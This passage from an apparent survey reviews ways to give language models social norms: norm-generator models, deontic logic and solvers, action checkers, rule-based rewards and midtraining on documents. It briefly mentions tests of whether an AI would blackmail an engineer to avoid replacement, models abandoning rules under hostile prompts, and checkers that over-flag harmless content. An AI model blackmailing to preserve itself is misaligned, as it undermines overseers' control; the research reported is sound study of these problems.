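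The content of a collection may matter more than its form. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (Kartiyasa, Cao and Li, 2026) used the same Indonesian test as Tonga and colleagues, but supplied plain-text facts extracted from 151 local journals. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points across seven models, compared with an average of about one point from the graph. These models differed from those tested with the graph and received 20 passages each, so the results don't directly compare the formats. But scholars who study Indonesian life wrote the journal articles, while the graph contained only GPT-4o's existing knowledge.

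The benefit of graph structure for social norms is therefore unproven. A better test would use customs with several steps that depend on one another, such as the arrangements between a proposal and a wedding, and compare giving the model those steps as a graph with giving them as plain sentences.

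## Can another model write the norm for the case at hand?

A collection or graph can supply only the norms that someone has stored in it. A second language model, the norm generator, can instead read each request as it arrives and write a few sentences about the norms that apply. The responder, the model that answers the user, then receives those sentences along with the request. For example, if someone asks for sunscreen advice, the generator might describe local expectations about clothing, and the responder can then discuss clothing in its answer.

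### A generator and a responder

If x is the request, n the written norms and y the answer, the design has two steps:

n = G(x)

y = R(x, n)

Developers can train the generator, G, without retraining the responder, R, so the method works even when R is a commercial model whose weights they can't change. One generator can also serve several responders.

A second model may help even when the responder has already learned the norm, because models often fail to apply what they have learned, as they did on the errands in NormAct. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about norms and laws in 50 countries, based on guidelines that GPT-4-turbo wrote and people checked. The questions don't state the relevant guideline, and GPT-4-turbo's answers scored only 38.0% for mentioning it, although the same model had written the guidelines. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in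 Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in two small models, which often identified a taboo when asked about it but then gave advice that ignored it. A generator that only has to state the norm might close part of this gap.

In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a small model called Canary, an early norm generator, to read a conversation, label how much caution it needed and, if it needed any, write a rule of thumb. They then gave Canary's rules to GPT-3 in 600 conversations that Canary had labelled as needing caution. Human judges preferred the replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them. Kim and colleagues kept the two models separate so that, when norms change, developers can update Canary without retraining the model that talks to people. Canary sometimes wrote irrelevant rules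 or treated harmless small talk as a problem.

### Training a model to state norms

Zhang and colleagues trained a cultural norm generator for their system, NORMCRAFT. They started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, drawn from the source material for NormAd and CultureAtlas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each norm into one or more short scenes and wrote the statement that the generator should produce for each scene.

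There are three kinds of scene. In some, nobody has acted yet, as when a visitor to a home in Israel sees a pile of shoes by the door and hesitates. In others, someone has followed the norm, and in the rest, someone has broken it. For 340 of the norms there is one scene of each kind. The other 270 have only a scene where someone breaks them, which makes 1,290 training examples.

The norm stays the same whether the person in the scene follows it or breaks it. A model that inferred the norm from the person's behaviour would write opposite norms for the two cases, and the training corrects this. In most of the scenes with a violation, the target statement also explains which part of the behaviour conflicts with the norm. In one, a visitor in Iraq follows the host into a side room after a family meal and carries on talking there. According to the target statement, visitors stay with the family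 and keep the conversation within the group. Following the host departs from this practice, which keeps conversation communal.

Like Delphi, NORMCRAFT's generator, Qwen3.5-9B, is a fine-tuned model. Delphi learned to write a judgement of each situation, but NORMCRAFT's training raises log p(r | s), the log-probability of a written norm r given the situation s. The instructions also forbid the generator to give advice or a verdict. Training took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor.

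### Coverage and Faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested the system on 483 cultural questions from SafeWorld. In most of them, the user describes behaviour that breaks a norm but asks about something else. For example, a user might ask only where to buy a green hat to give someone in China, where the gift can offend.

A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lists the claims about norms in each answer and marks those that match the reference norm. For answer i, nᵢ is the number of claims and mᵢ the number that match. Over N answers, the two measures are:

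Coverage = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ > 0]

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1)

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so Coverage is the share of answers that mention the reference norm. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims that match the reference norm. An answer that makes four claims, one of which matches, counts fully towards Coverage but scores only 0.25 for Faithfulness. The "max" avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, and gives that answer a score of zero.

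Neither measure shows whether the advice was good. Mentioning more norms can raise an answer's chance of a match, and so its Coverage. Faithfulness penalises true claims that are not in the reference.

Yin and colleagues, who devised both measures, defined Coverage slightly differently, as the share of the reference norms that an answer mentions, though the two definitions agree when a question has only one reference norm. They also applied the measures only to questions where the user's behaviour breaks a norm. In 76 of the 483 NORMCRAFT test questions, the user is already following the norm. Yin and colleagues included such questions to check that a model can help without raising a false alarm, so a good answer may not need to mention the norm, but Zhang and colleagues count mentioning it as a success.

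### How the generator compares with retrieval and fine-tuning

The responder in the main test was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Besides SafeWorld, Zhang and colleagues used 1,885 advice requests from CultureBank and 2,315 multiple-choice social studies questions from a test called SOCIAL.

| Help for the responder | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
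|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning on model answers | 58.8% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 34.9% | 83.5% |
| Three retrieved training norms | 50.9% | 30.8% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 93.9% |
| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% | 94.6% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% | 94.8% |
| Trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% | 97.7% |

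The fine-tuned responder learned to imitate good answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for the generator's training scenes. This raised SafeWorld Coverage by 6 points, compared with 24 for the trained generator. It also lowered the SOCIAL score by more than 10 points, mostly because the responder had learned to write paragraphs and no longer followed the multiple-choice format. Leaving the responder unchanged avoids this problem.

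The results were less favourable on CultureBank, where the trained generator barely changed Coverage and the fine-tuned responder had higher Faithfulness. The small responder already mentioned the reference norm in about four fifths of its answers, so the generator had less to add.

The retrieval store held about 2,000 statements from the generator's own training set, covering only 610 norms, so most questions probably had no matching entry. Searching those norms didn't help, which shows that the generator does more than repeat them, but not that it would beat retrieval from a large and relevant collection. Yin and colleagues tested something closer to that by retrieving guidelines from SafeWorld's own database, which raised GPT-4-turbo's Coverage only from 38.0% to 40.7%. Giving the model the correct guideline raised Coverage to 50.7%, so it often left out the right norm even when it was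 given it.

The trained generator and the small responder together have about 13 billion weights. On SafeWorld they outperformed an unaided 27-billion-weight model from the same family, which reached 65.4% Coverage, so extra size alone can't explain the gain.

A hint in the generator's instructions may explain some of this result. For 407 of the 483 questions, the generator was told to identify the norm that the behaviour violates, but the responder working alone was not told that anyone had violated a norm. A hint alone helped some models a great deal in LoSoNA. On SafeWorld, however, instructions to consider regional differences raised GPT-4-turbo's Coverage by 4 points or lowered it by 6, depending on where Yin and colleagues placed them in the input. Nobody has tested a control in which the responder gets the same hint but no norms.

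### Does the generator need training?

An untrained generator, the same Qwen3.5-9B model with the same instructions but before fine-tuning, accounts for 20 of the 24 points gained in SafeWorld Coverage. Most of the gain on that measure therefore comes from having a separate model write down the norm, with the hint, before the responder answers.

Human scoring further weakens the case for training. Two people scored four systems' answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. The table gives their average scores.

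| Help for the responder | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on model answers | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| Trained generator | 73.0% | 45.8% |

The untrained generator with three examples did slightly better than the trained one, but the sample is too small to rank them. The 95% interval for the difference in Coverage runs from 14 points in favour of the untrained generator to 10 points in favour of the trained one. Coverage was clearly higher with the trained generator than with no help (an interval of 9 to 35 points) or with fine-tuning (7 to 30 points). The human evaluation therefore supports the two-model design but provides no evidence that training the generator works better than giving it three examples.

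Judging by the automatic scores, training seems to make the generator more precise without making it find more norms. Zhang and colleagues trained generators of five sizes. SafeWorld Faithfulness rose by 3 to 10 points at every size, but SafeWorld Coverage rose noticeably only for the 9-billion-weight model and fell by more than 2 points for two of the others. Training may also have taught some models to follow the output format. The software rejects malformed output, and on CultureBank a rejected output scores zero. The smallest generator's CultureBank Coverage rose from 27.6% to 76.9% with training, and better formatting could account for part of that increase.

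A stronger model can write norms well without training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, the small responder reached 84.3% Coverage on SafeWorld, higher than with the trained generator, though its Faithfulness was lower, at 49.4%. A developer who can afford to call a model like that for every request may have little reason to train a small generator.

Another alternative to training is to have a model criticise the norms before they are used. In *SPRI*, a method by Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), a model writes principles for the request, and a critic model scores them from 1 to 5 and explains what is wrong. The first model revises the principles until they score at least 4 or it has gone through four rounds. It then writes an answer, which is scored against the principles and revised in the same way. Zhan and colleagues tested this on 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional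 support, using GPT-4 as the judge, and compared it with giving the model principles written by psychologists. The model was shown one of the psychologists' principles as an example when writing its own. Its own principles improved how well its answers followed the psychologists' guidance by 6.1% on average, about half the 11.3% improvement from the psychologists' principles. These principles describe good emotional support, so the result may not carry over to social norms.

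In other fields, an untrained adviser can make a larger model less accurate. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a small model advise GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. They then trained the adviser by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the larger model got the right answer, and accuracy rose to 76.8%. This training requires a reliable score for the final answer, which tax calculations have but advice about manners usually lacks. That is a reason to train on written norms instead.

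### Small responders gain the most

Zhang and colleagues paired the trained generator with 14 responders from five model families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights. On SafeWorld, all 14 improved on both measures, and coverage rose by 13.5 to 36.4 points. Across three sizes of Qwen3.5, the gain shrank as the responder grew.

| Responder | SafeWorld Coverage alone | With the generator | SOCIAL accuracy alone | With the generator |
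|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 29.2% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.4% | 76.8% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.4% | 78.9% | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The trend is less regular in Google's Gemma 3 family, where Coverage rose by 24.6 points for the 1B model, 28.0 for the 4B model and 17.6 for the 27B model. On SOCIAL, ten of the eleven responders tested improved. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B, which already answered 99.3% of the questions correctly without a smaller model's notes and so had almost no room to improve. With the notes, it lost 0.4 points, or about ten questions.

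With the generator's help, the 4B and 27B responders reached nearly the same Coverage on SafeWorld. This suggests that the generator's norms had become the limit, which fits with the 4B model reaching higher Coverage when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the norms. The smallest responder with help matched the largest one without it, but the generator adds another 9 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the added cost or delay.

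None of the responders was a frontier model. The work on trained advisers suggests that how much a frontier model gains depends on what it doesn't already know. Asawa and colleagues trained one adviser for translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 could already do most of what the adviser had learned. The tax adviser raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. So a strong responder will probably gain little from a generator on well-known etiquette, and more on norms it doesn't know, if the generator knows them.

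### When the written norm is wrong

A generator can write a false norm as fluently as a true one, and the responder will often follow it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 9,261 scenes based on the Cultural Atlas. In one scene, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present. The true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the false version is that they do. The table shows how often three open models gave free-form advice that matched the true norm.

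| Text in the input | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

A false norm lowered Llama's and Gemma's accuracy more than a true one raised it. The models still had the right knowledge. With the false norm in view, they got only about a fifth of the questions right that they had answered correctly when given only the country. When the researchers blocked the models' internal access to the words of the false norm, that share rose to more than 85%.

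The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, each of the three models gave the right advice in less than 8% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the share rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Given these results, the warning in the NORMCRAFT prompts that the supplied norms may be incomplete or wrong is sensible. But Zhang and colleagues did not test how responders react when the generator makes a mistake.

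It is also unclear how often the generator makes a mistake. Nearly half of the claims in the answers on SafeWorld didn't match the reference, but many of those may be true. Yin and colleagues included a third measure, Factuality, which checks each claim against the web. Zhang and colleagues did not report it, but they had a judge compare the generator's norms directly with the references on a scale from 0 to 4. The average on SafeWorld was about 2.3, where 2 means that the norm is partly right but misses or changes something important.

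The generator was also never trained to withhold a norm, because all 1,290 training examples contain one. Canary could label a conversation as casual and write no rule. *AdviSD* (2026) describes a newer adviser for general tasks that can also give no advice, and it gave none at 7 of 13 steps in one recorded booking task. A norm generator in everyday use would need a similar option, since most requests don't raise etiquette questions.

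Developers can also train the responder to be more sceptical. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on examples that included false norms and answers correcting them. The models then gave the right advice in 85% to 93% of cases where the norm was false, even for countries left out of the training. But they became 5 to 7 points less likely to give the right advice when the norm was true, and less willing to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scene.

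## Can norms be written as rules that software checks or enforces?

A language model can read a norm and still break it, as the models in NormAct often did. If the norm is written as code, ordinary software draws the same conclusion every time the norm's conditions hold. But someone has to write the norm in a form the software can run, and the software has to be given the facts of the situation.

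### Must, may and must not

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians write O(a) for "a is obligatory", P(a) for "a is permitted" and F(a) for "a is forbidden". With ¬ standing for "not", obligation is enough to define the other two:

F(a) = O(¬a)

P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

So an action is forbidden if people must refrain from it, and permitted if they need not refrain from it.

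Most norms hold only in some circumstances. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, therefore treat each norm as a rule with the structure "IF conditions THEN conclusion". A household where guests take their shoes off, unless they need them for medical reasons, might have these rules:

r₁: guest, indoors ⇒ O(shoes off)

r₂: guest, indoors, medical need ⇒ P(shoes on)

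r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. For most guests only r₁ applies, so they must take their shoes off. For a guest with an orthopaedic boot, both rules apply and their conclusions contradict each other. The last line gives r₂ priority, so the boot stays on. Without that line, the program could not resolve the contradiction.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If the host has suitable slippers to lend, a rule r₃ with priority over r₂ could make "shoes off" obligatory again. The program also depends on the facts it receives. Many logic programs treat anything they can't prove as false, so if nobody has entered the guest's medical need, such a program applies r₁, whereas a human host would notice the guest limping and ask about it.

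### Which norm wins

In this example a person set the priority by hand, which would be a lot of work for thousands of norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) proposes a way to work out the result from what someone said and when. For example, if your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, and now asks you to help her cook these vegetables, the calculus has to establish what she currently wants.

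It labels each action obligatory (Obl), impermissible (Imp) or optional (Opt), where optional means neither obligatory nor impermissible. It also assumes that norms spread between related actions. Obligations spread to more general actions. If you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must wear head protection on a bike. Prohibitions spread to more specific actions, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. If p → q means that doing p always involves doing q, then:

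if p → q, then Obl(p) → Obl(q)

if p → q, then Imp(q) → Imp(p)

Each of these inferences is a default that a later, contradictory statement can override. The sister's new request therefore makes an exception to her old ban. You must help with the vegetables, but you still must not help with other cooking. If she had made the statements in the opposite order, the general ban would have cancelled the request completely.

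Olson and colleagues prove results like these for each type of conflict. They also argue that a popular tie-breaker, "the most specific norm wins", is misleading. For example, "you must cook" and "you must not cook vegetables" don't conflict, because you can obey both by cooking something else, but the specific norm seems to win whichever is stated first. When two norms do conflict, the calculus applies the later one.

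Following the later statement suits a record of one person's changing wishes, but it can give odd results. Suppose a host first says that guests with a medical need may keep their shoes on, and a week later says "no shoes indoors". Both statements cover a guest with an orthopaedic boot, so the calculus follows the later one and the exception disappears, though most people would assume it still held. In a norm collection written by thousands of strangers, the order of the entries means even less. Olson and colleagues leave merging different people's norms to future work, and they offer proofs but no tests on language models.

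The rule that obligations spread to more general actions also has a well-known problem. In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that anyone who posts a letter also posts it or burns it, so under the rule a duty to post the letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Governatori and Mullins treat whether norms should spread in this way as a choice for the designer of a legal logic.

### A model reads and a program judges

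Programmers have been turning written rules into logic since at least 1986, when Sergot, Kowalski and others encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. A person had to enter the facts of each case, which language models can now do. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) describes a design in which a model identifies the people and things in a text and extracts their relevant properties, then a solver (software that works out what follows from a set of logical conditions) applies the rule. Given the message "Mum's coming, she'll be in her surgical boot", the model would identify a guest and her medical need, and the solver would apply r₁ and r₂.

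This design depends on the solver. In SNIC, the test about ambiguous requests such as the one for a mug, Abrams and colleagues added a Prolog description of each scene to the ordinary one. Mean accuracy stayed at about 44%, though individual models' scores changed a lot in both directions. Granite-3 2B rose from 27.5% to 46.7%, for example, while Phi-4 3.8B fell from 54.0% to 38.7%. But the Prolog described only the objects and people, not the norms, and the models read it as extra text, with no solver to run it. The result shows that logical notation doesn't help a model by itself, but leaves open whether a solver would have helped.

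*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared a solver with models that applied the rules themselves, using 225 cases from immigration rules, an invented law on certifying spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. In the hard cases, as in the shoe example with slippers, A is required unless B applies, but C can override B. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. In all seven failed cases, it rejected someone who qualified. The researchers reran each of these cases ten times, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. A prompt designed to fix this reduced the wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%.

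By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.4 had likewise improved from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance cases. Both models are old, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. The researchers are more convincing when they argue that a rule base is stable. It stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a company that tests a model in March may unknowingly be using a different one in April.

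Simpson and colleagues' own engine necessarily scored 100%, because the benchmark's answers came from the same formal rules that the engine runs. A fairer test used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, an independent set of legal questions. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models, with a lead of up to 41 percentage points over the Anthropic models. But Simpson and colleagues chose the nine tasks from 162, and their company is deploying the engine.

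### Misread facts and misapplied rules

A solver can prevent mistakes in applying a rule, but not mistakes in reading the situation. Finding out which matter more requires separating them, as *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) did for tax, airline baggage, housing and immigration rules. Models received the rules and a case, and either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program that a solver ran. The researchers examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. The table gives the causes of failure when the models wrote programs without seeing any examples.

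| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Claims about tax law | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | none | none | 22.7% |

In more than half of the failures on tax owed, the model chose the right rule but entered the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. In housing law, nearly all the failures involved the wrong rule. The housing questions contain only about 23 tokens of case description, so there is little to misread. All these errors were in the program before the solver ran it, so the solver produced wrong answers even though it executed the program correctly.

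Writing a program helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the hard baggage cases, o3 was right 37.8% of the time when it answered directly and 18.5% when it wrote a program unaided. With example programs to copy from, it reached 90.8%. Every baggage case uses the same airline policy, so the examples probably showed the model how to code that policy, help it did not have when answering directly. On yes-or-no claims about tax law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 70.0 when it answered directly and 43.9 or less when it wrote programs. Each set contains only 28 to 80 cases, so the margins of error are wide. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty, so the error rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary cases.

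One advantage of programs is that a broken one often doesn't run at all, so an assistant could notice the failure and ask a person. When a model answers directly, its wrong answers usually look like its correct ones.

Language models sometimes err only in applying a rule. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes a case in which unpaid fees accrue interest unless an exception applies. The model identified the relevant facts but applied the exception backwards and concluded that no interest was due. A solver with a correctly coded rule would not have made this mistake.

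However, the rules can be coded incorrectly. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) lists errors that models make when they translate legal text into logic. They may invent conditions, or join conditions with "and" where the text means "or". In one example, the text allowed a company to close a complaint if the consumer consented, but the model's translation required the company to close it. That error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur. In the shoe example, the same error would require a guest with a surgical boot to keep it on, instead of allowing it.

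None of these tests covers social norms. A household has fewer and simpler rules than a tax code, but its situations are harder to describe, so misread facts would probably cause a larger share of the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues offer some support for this. They asked models the same questions about norms in everyday stories, presented as text and as comic strips, and the models did worse with the comic strips. Since the norms were the same, most of the difference presumably came from misreading the scene.

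### Principles that vote in Delphi

The hybrid version of Delphi, described by Jiang and colleagues, applies rules to everyday morality. Its ten principles, such as "do not kill", come from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The system first splits a situation, such as "shooting a bear to save your child", into parts and has GPT-3 rephrase the situation. Delphi then rates the whole, each part and each rephrasing. For example, it rates shooting a bear as negative and saving your child as positive.

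To apply the principles, the system needs information about the situation. COMET, the model that generates likely causes and effects of events, supplies inferences such as "kills a bear". Software then counts words related to each principle. If words about protecting life outweigh words about killing, the rule on killing gives a neutral verdict instead of a negative one.

The system now has a set of judgements, some of which contradict each other. It decides which to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

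Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that judgement's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 0 if the system keeps both and 1 otherwise, so keeping both loses a point. The final verdict is the majority view among the remaining judgements, which is neutral for the bear.

Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its rephrasings have a weight of 3, while each symbolic rule has a weight of 1, so Delphi's verdicts can override a principle such as "Do not kill." This helps explain why adding the principles changed Delphi's accuracy so little. A developer who wants to rule out a particular verdict therefore needs a separate check that cannot be overridden.

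### Checking an action before it happens

A checker can provide such a veto by comparing a planned action or drafted answer with a written policy and blocking whatever breaks it. To prevent the smoothie before dawn, a rule might block noisy appliances between 10pm and 7am. The checker needs only a clock and a list of noisy appliances. Olson remarks in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that Google Assistant doesn't know why it shouldn't tell a sleeping person the weather, apart from specifically timed alerts. A timer can still prevent the noise without understanding sleep.

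Many norms require more judgement, so a language model has to do the checking. Abrams and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which He, Ranathunga and others asked models to detect broken norms in descriptions of household tasks. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 100%, depending on the kind of norm. At the lower end, a checker would miss many violations or stop many harmless actions.

Splitting a policy into parts can reduce false alarms. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) tested this on online hate speech. Models working alone caught nearly all the illegal posts but also flagged many legal ones, because they tended to treat offensive posts as illegal. In the split design, fixed code lists the elements of the offence, a model judges whether the post meets each one, and the code combines the answers. This reduced the over-flagging, but with identical code and prompts,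 some models still flagged too much and others too little. One caught every illegal post in an expert-labelled set but produced 12 false alarms, the most of any model in that design. For screening large volumes of posts, the paper suggests using a capable model alone, with a short prompt to save tokens.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, object to external checkers in general because they leave the agent's own reasoning unchanged. AgentSpec, for example, intercepts an agent's actions and tests them against predefined rules. The paper proposes that the agent instead consult the rules before each important action, and then go ahead, change the plan or ask a person. The rules have four layers, ranging from the whole organisation to the particular situation, and an action has to satisfy all of them.

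Bandara and colleagues argue largely by analogy with employees, who comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules that others enforce. But they concede that a language model doesn't internalise rules in this sense, that it can give different answers to the same question, and that a hostile prompt can make it abandon a rule. A clock-based check has none of these weaknesses. The two approaches can also be combined, so that the agent reasons about the norm and a simple program blocks the few actions that must never happen.

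### Rules that grade answers in training

Developers can also use written rules to score a model's answers during training. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which used a short list of principles in plain English. A model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices, instead of human judgements of which answer was less harmful, to produce the rewards for reinforcement learning.

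OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a formula combines the estimates into a score. Narrow statements are easier to grade consistently than a broad principle, and developers can see which one lowered a score.

More recent methods keep the written standard but change how models use it. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, the grading model reads the policy, and the model being trained learns to recall the relevant parts and reason about them before it answers. In rubric-based training, a person or a model writes a separate checklist for each request. A condolence note, for example, might gain points for naming the person who died and lose points for giving advice on moving on.

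Developers have used these methods mainly for their own safety policies and for the quality of answers, so this work provides little direct evidence about etiquette. Bandara and colleagues point out that such training makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it. A grader that misjudges tone will repeatedly reward the wrong tone, and the responder will learn it.

The grader is more reliable when software can check an answer exactly, but the training still has limits. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B to write Prolog for their rule tasks. With example programs in its input, the model's accuracy on hard baggage cases rose from 15.9% to 53.5% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and to 60.4% after two further kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap. Accuracy on tax calculations stayed below 10% regardless of the training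 used.

### Who decides what counts as rude?

The main arguments for coded rules are that people can predict what a system using them will do and find out why it did it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe how older expert systems stored knowledge as explicit facts and IF–THEN rules, separate from the program that reasoned with it. A developer could trace each conclusion step by step. Adding a rule also changed the system permanently, unlike putting one in a language model's input. Such systems could work very well within a narrow field, as MYCIN did in diagnosing blood infections, where it performed at least as well as human experts.

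However, expert systems failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and writing enough rules by hand took too long. Social norms make both problems worse because they rely on words such as "rude". Someone who codes the rule "don't leave a party in a rude way" has to decide whether leaving without saying goodbye counts as rude. That depends on the size of the party, how well the guest knows the host, and the country. NormBank's workers tried to write down conditions like these, and other people often disagreed with them.

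One way to handle a vague word is to replace it with something measurable, as the quiet hours do for the blender. The resulting rule is predictable but crude. It would stop someone from making a smoothie at 5am in an otherwise empty house, but allow the blender at 8pm beside a sleeping baby. People can add exceptions for such cases, but only if they think of them in advance.

Another option is to use a language model to classify whether something is rude and code for the rest. The code can guarantee that a medical need overrides the shoe rule, even though a model identifies who has a medical need. People can still inspect the exceptions and priorities, but the classification of rudeness is only as predictable as the model. If the developer updates the model without notice, the instability that worried Simpson and colleagues returns.

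Language models can also write the rules, which removes much of the manual work. Simpson and colleagues use them for this and have experts test the rules before the engine runs them. They acknowledge that the uncertainty remains, but people can examine it once at that stage instead of facing it in every decision. This works well for a statute because the experts can compare the code with an official text. Rudeness has no official text, so the people who write and approve the rule also decide what the norm is.

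## Does training on documents that explain norms work better than training on examples?

An AI developer can decide how its own model should behave, even though people may disagree about what counts as rude. Anthropic, OpenAI and others write these decisions down in model specifications, often with reasons. Document training means turning such a specification into a large body of ordinary prose, such as memos, articles and stories, and training the model on it.

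Nearly all the evidence concerns an AI's own conduct, for example whether it would blackmail an engineer to prevent its replacement. In the most favourable experiments, training on documents and examples together worked much better than training on examples alone. Other teams found that the effect faded with later training. Some of the benefit seems to come from explaining reasons, which examples can do too.

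### From a specification to memos and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes training documents from the constitution, its specification for Claude. A Claude model first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its doubts about AI progress. For each subtype, Claude reads the constitution and drafts several documents. A fresh copy of Claude then checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.

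The instructions forbid invented experts, dates and events, because the model might learn them as facts. They also ask for varied tones, including some criticism of the constitution. A story about an AI that behaves well does not have to mention the constitution. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's. To teach the blender rule this way, a developer might generate a letter from a building manager, an advice column, and a story about someone who waits until eight to make a smoothie.

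Document training usually comes after pretraining on general text and before fine-tuning on sample conversations and any reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore call it midtraining. For a document made up of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, it adjusts the weights to raise

Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

so the model learns to predict every token from the ones before it. Demonstration fine-tuning, as with Delphi, raises only the probability of the desired answer, given the request.

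A model trained on the building manager's letter learns to predict letters like it. Developers hope the model will also act on the letter when it later works as an assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found some support for this hope. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a temptation, behaves well and has reasons for doing so. Given a choice between a good and a bad action in similar scenarios, this model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

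The difference partly survived fine-tuning. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so the method is practical for developers who already have a base model. But the models only had to pick the better of two printed options, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

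### One set of cheese preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents can show a model what a set of examples is meant to teach. The examples were chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A model could learn from these chats to favour affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses.

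The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The first copy tended to prefer cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less.

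Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and found a less consistent effect. They point out that documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things even without any cheese chats. To show that documents change what a model learns from examples, they have to make more difference when the examples are present. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, D stands for documents and E for examples, the condition is

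T(D, E) − T(no D, E) > T(D, no E) − T(no D, no E)

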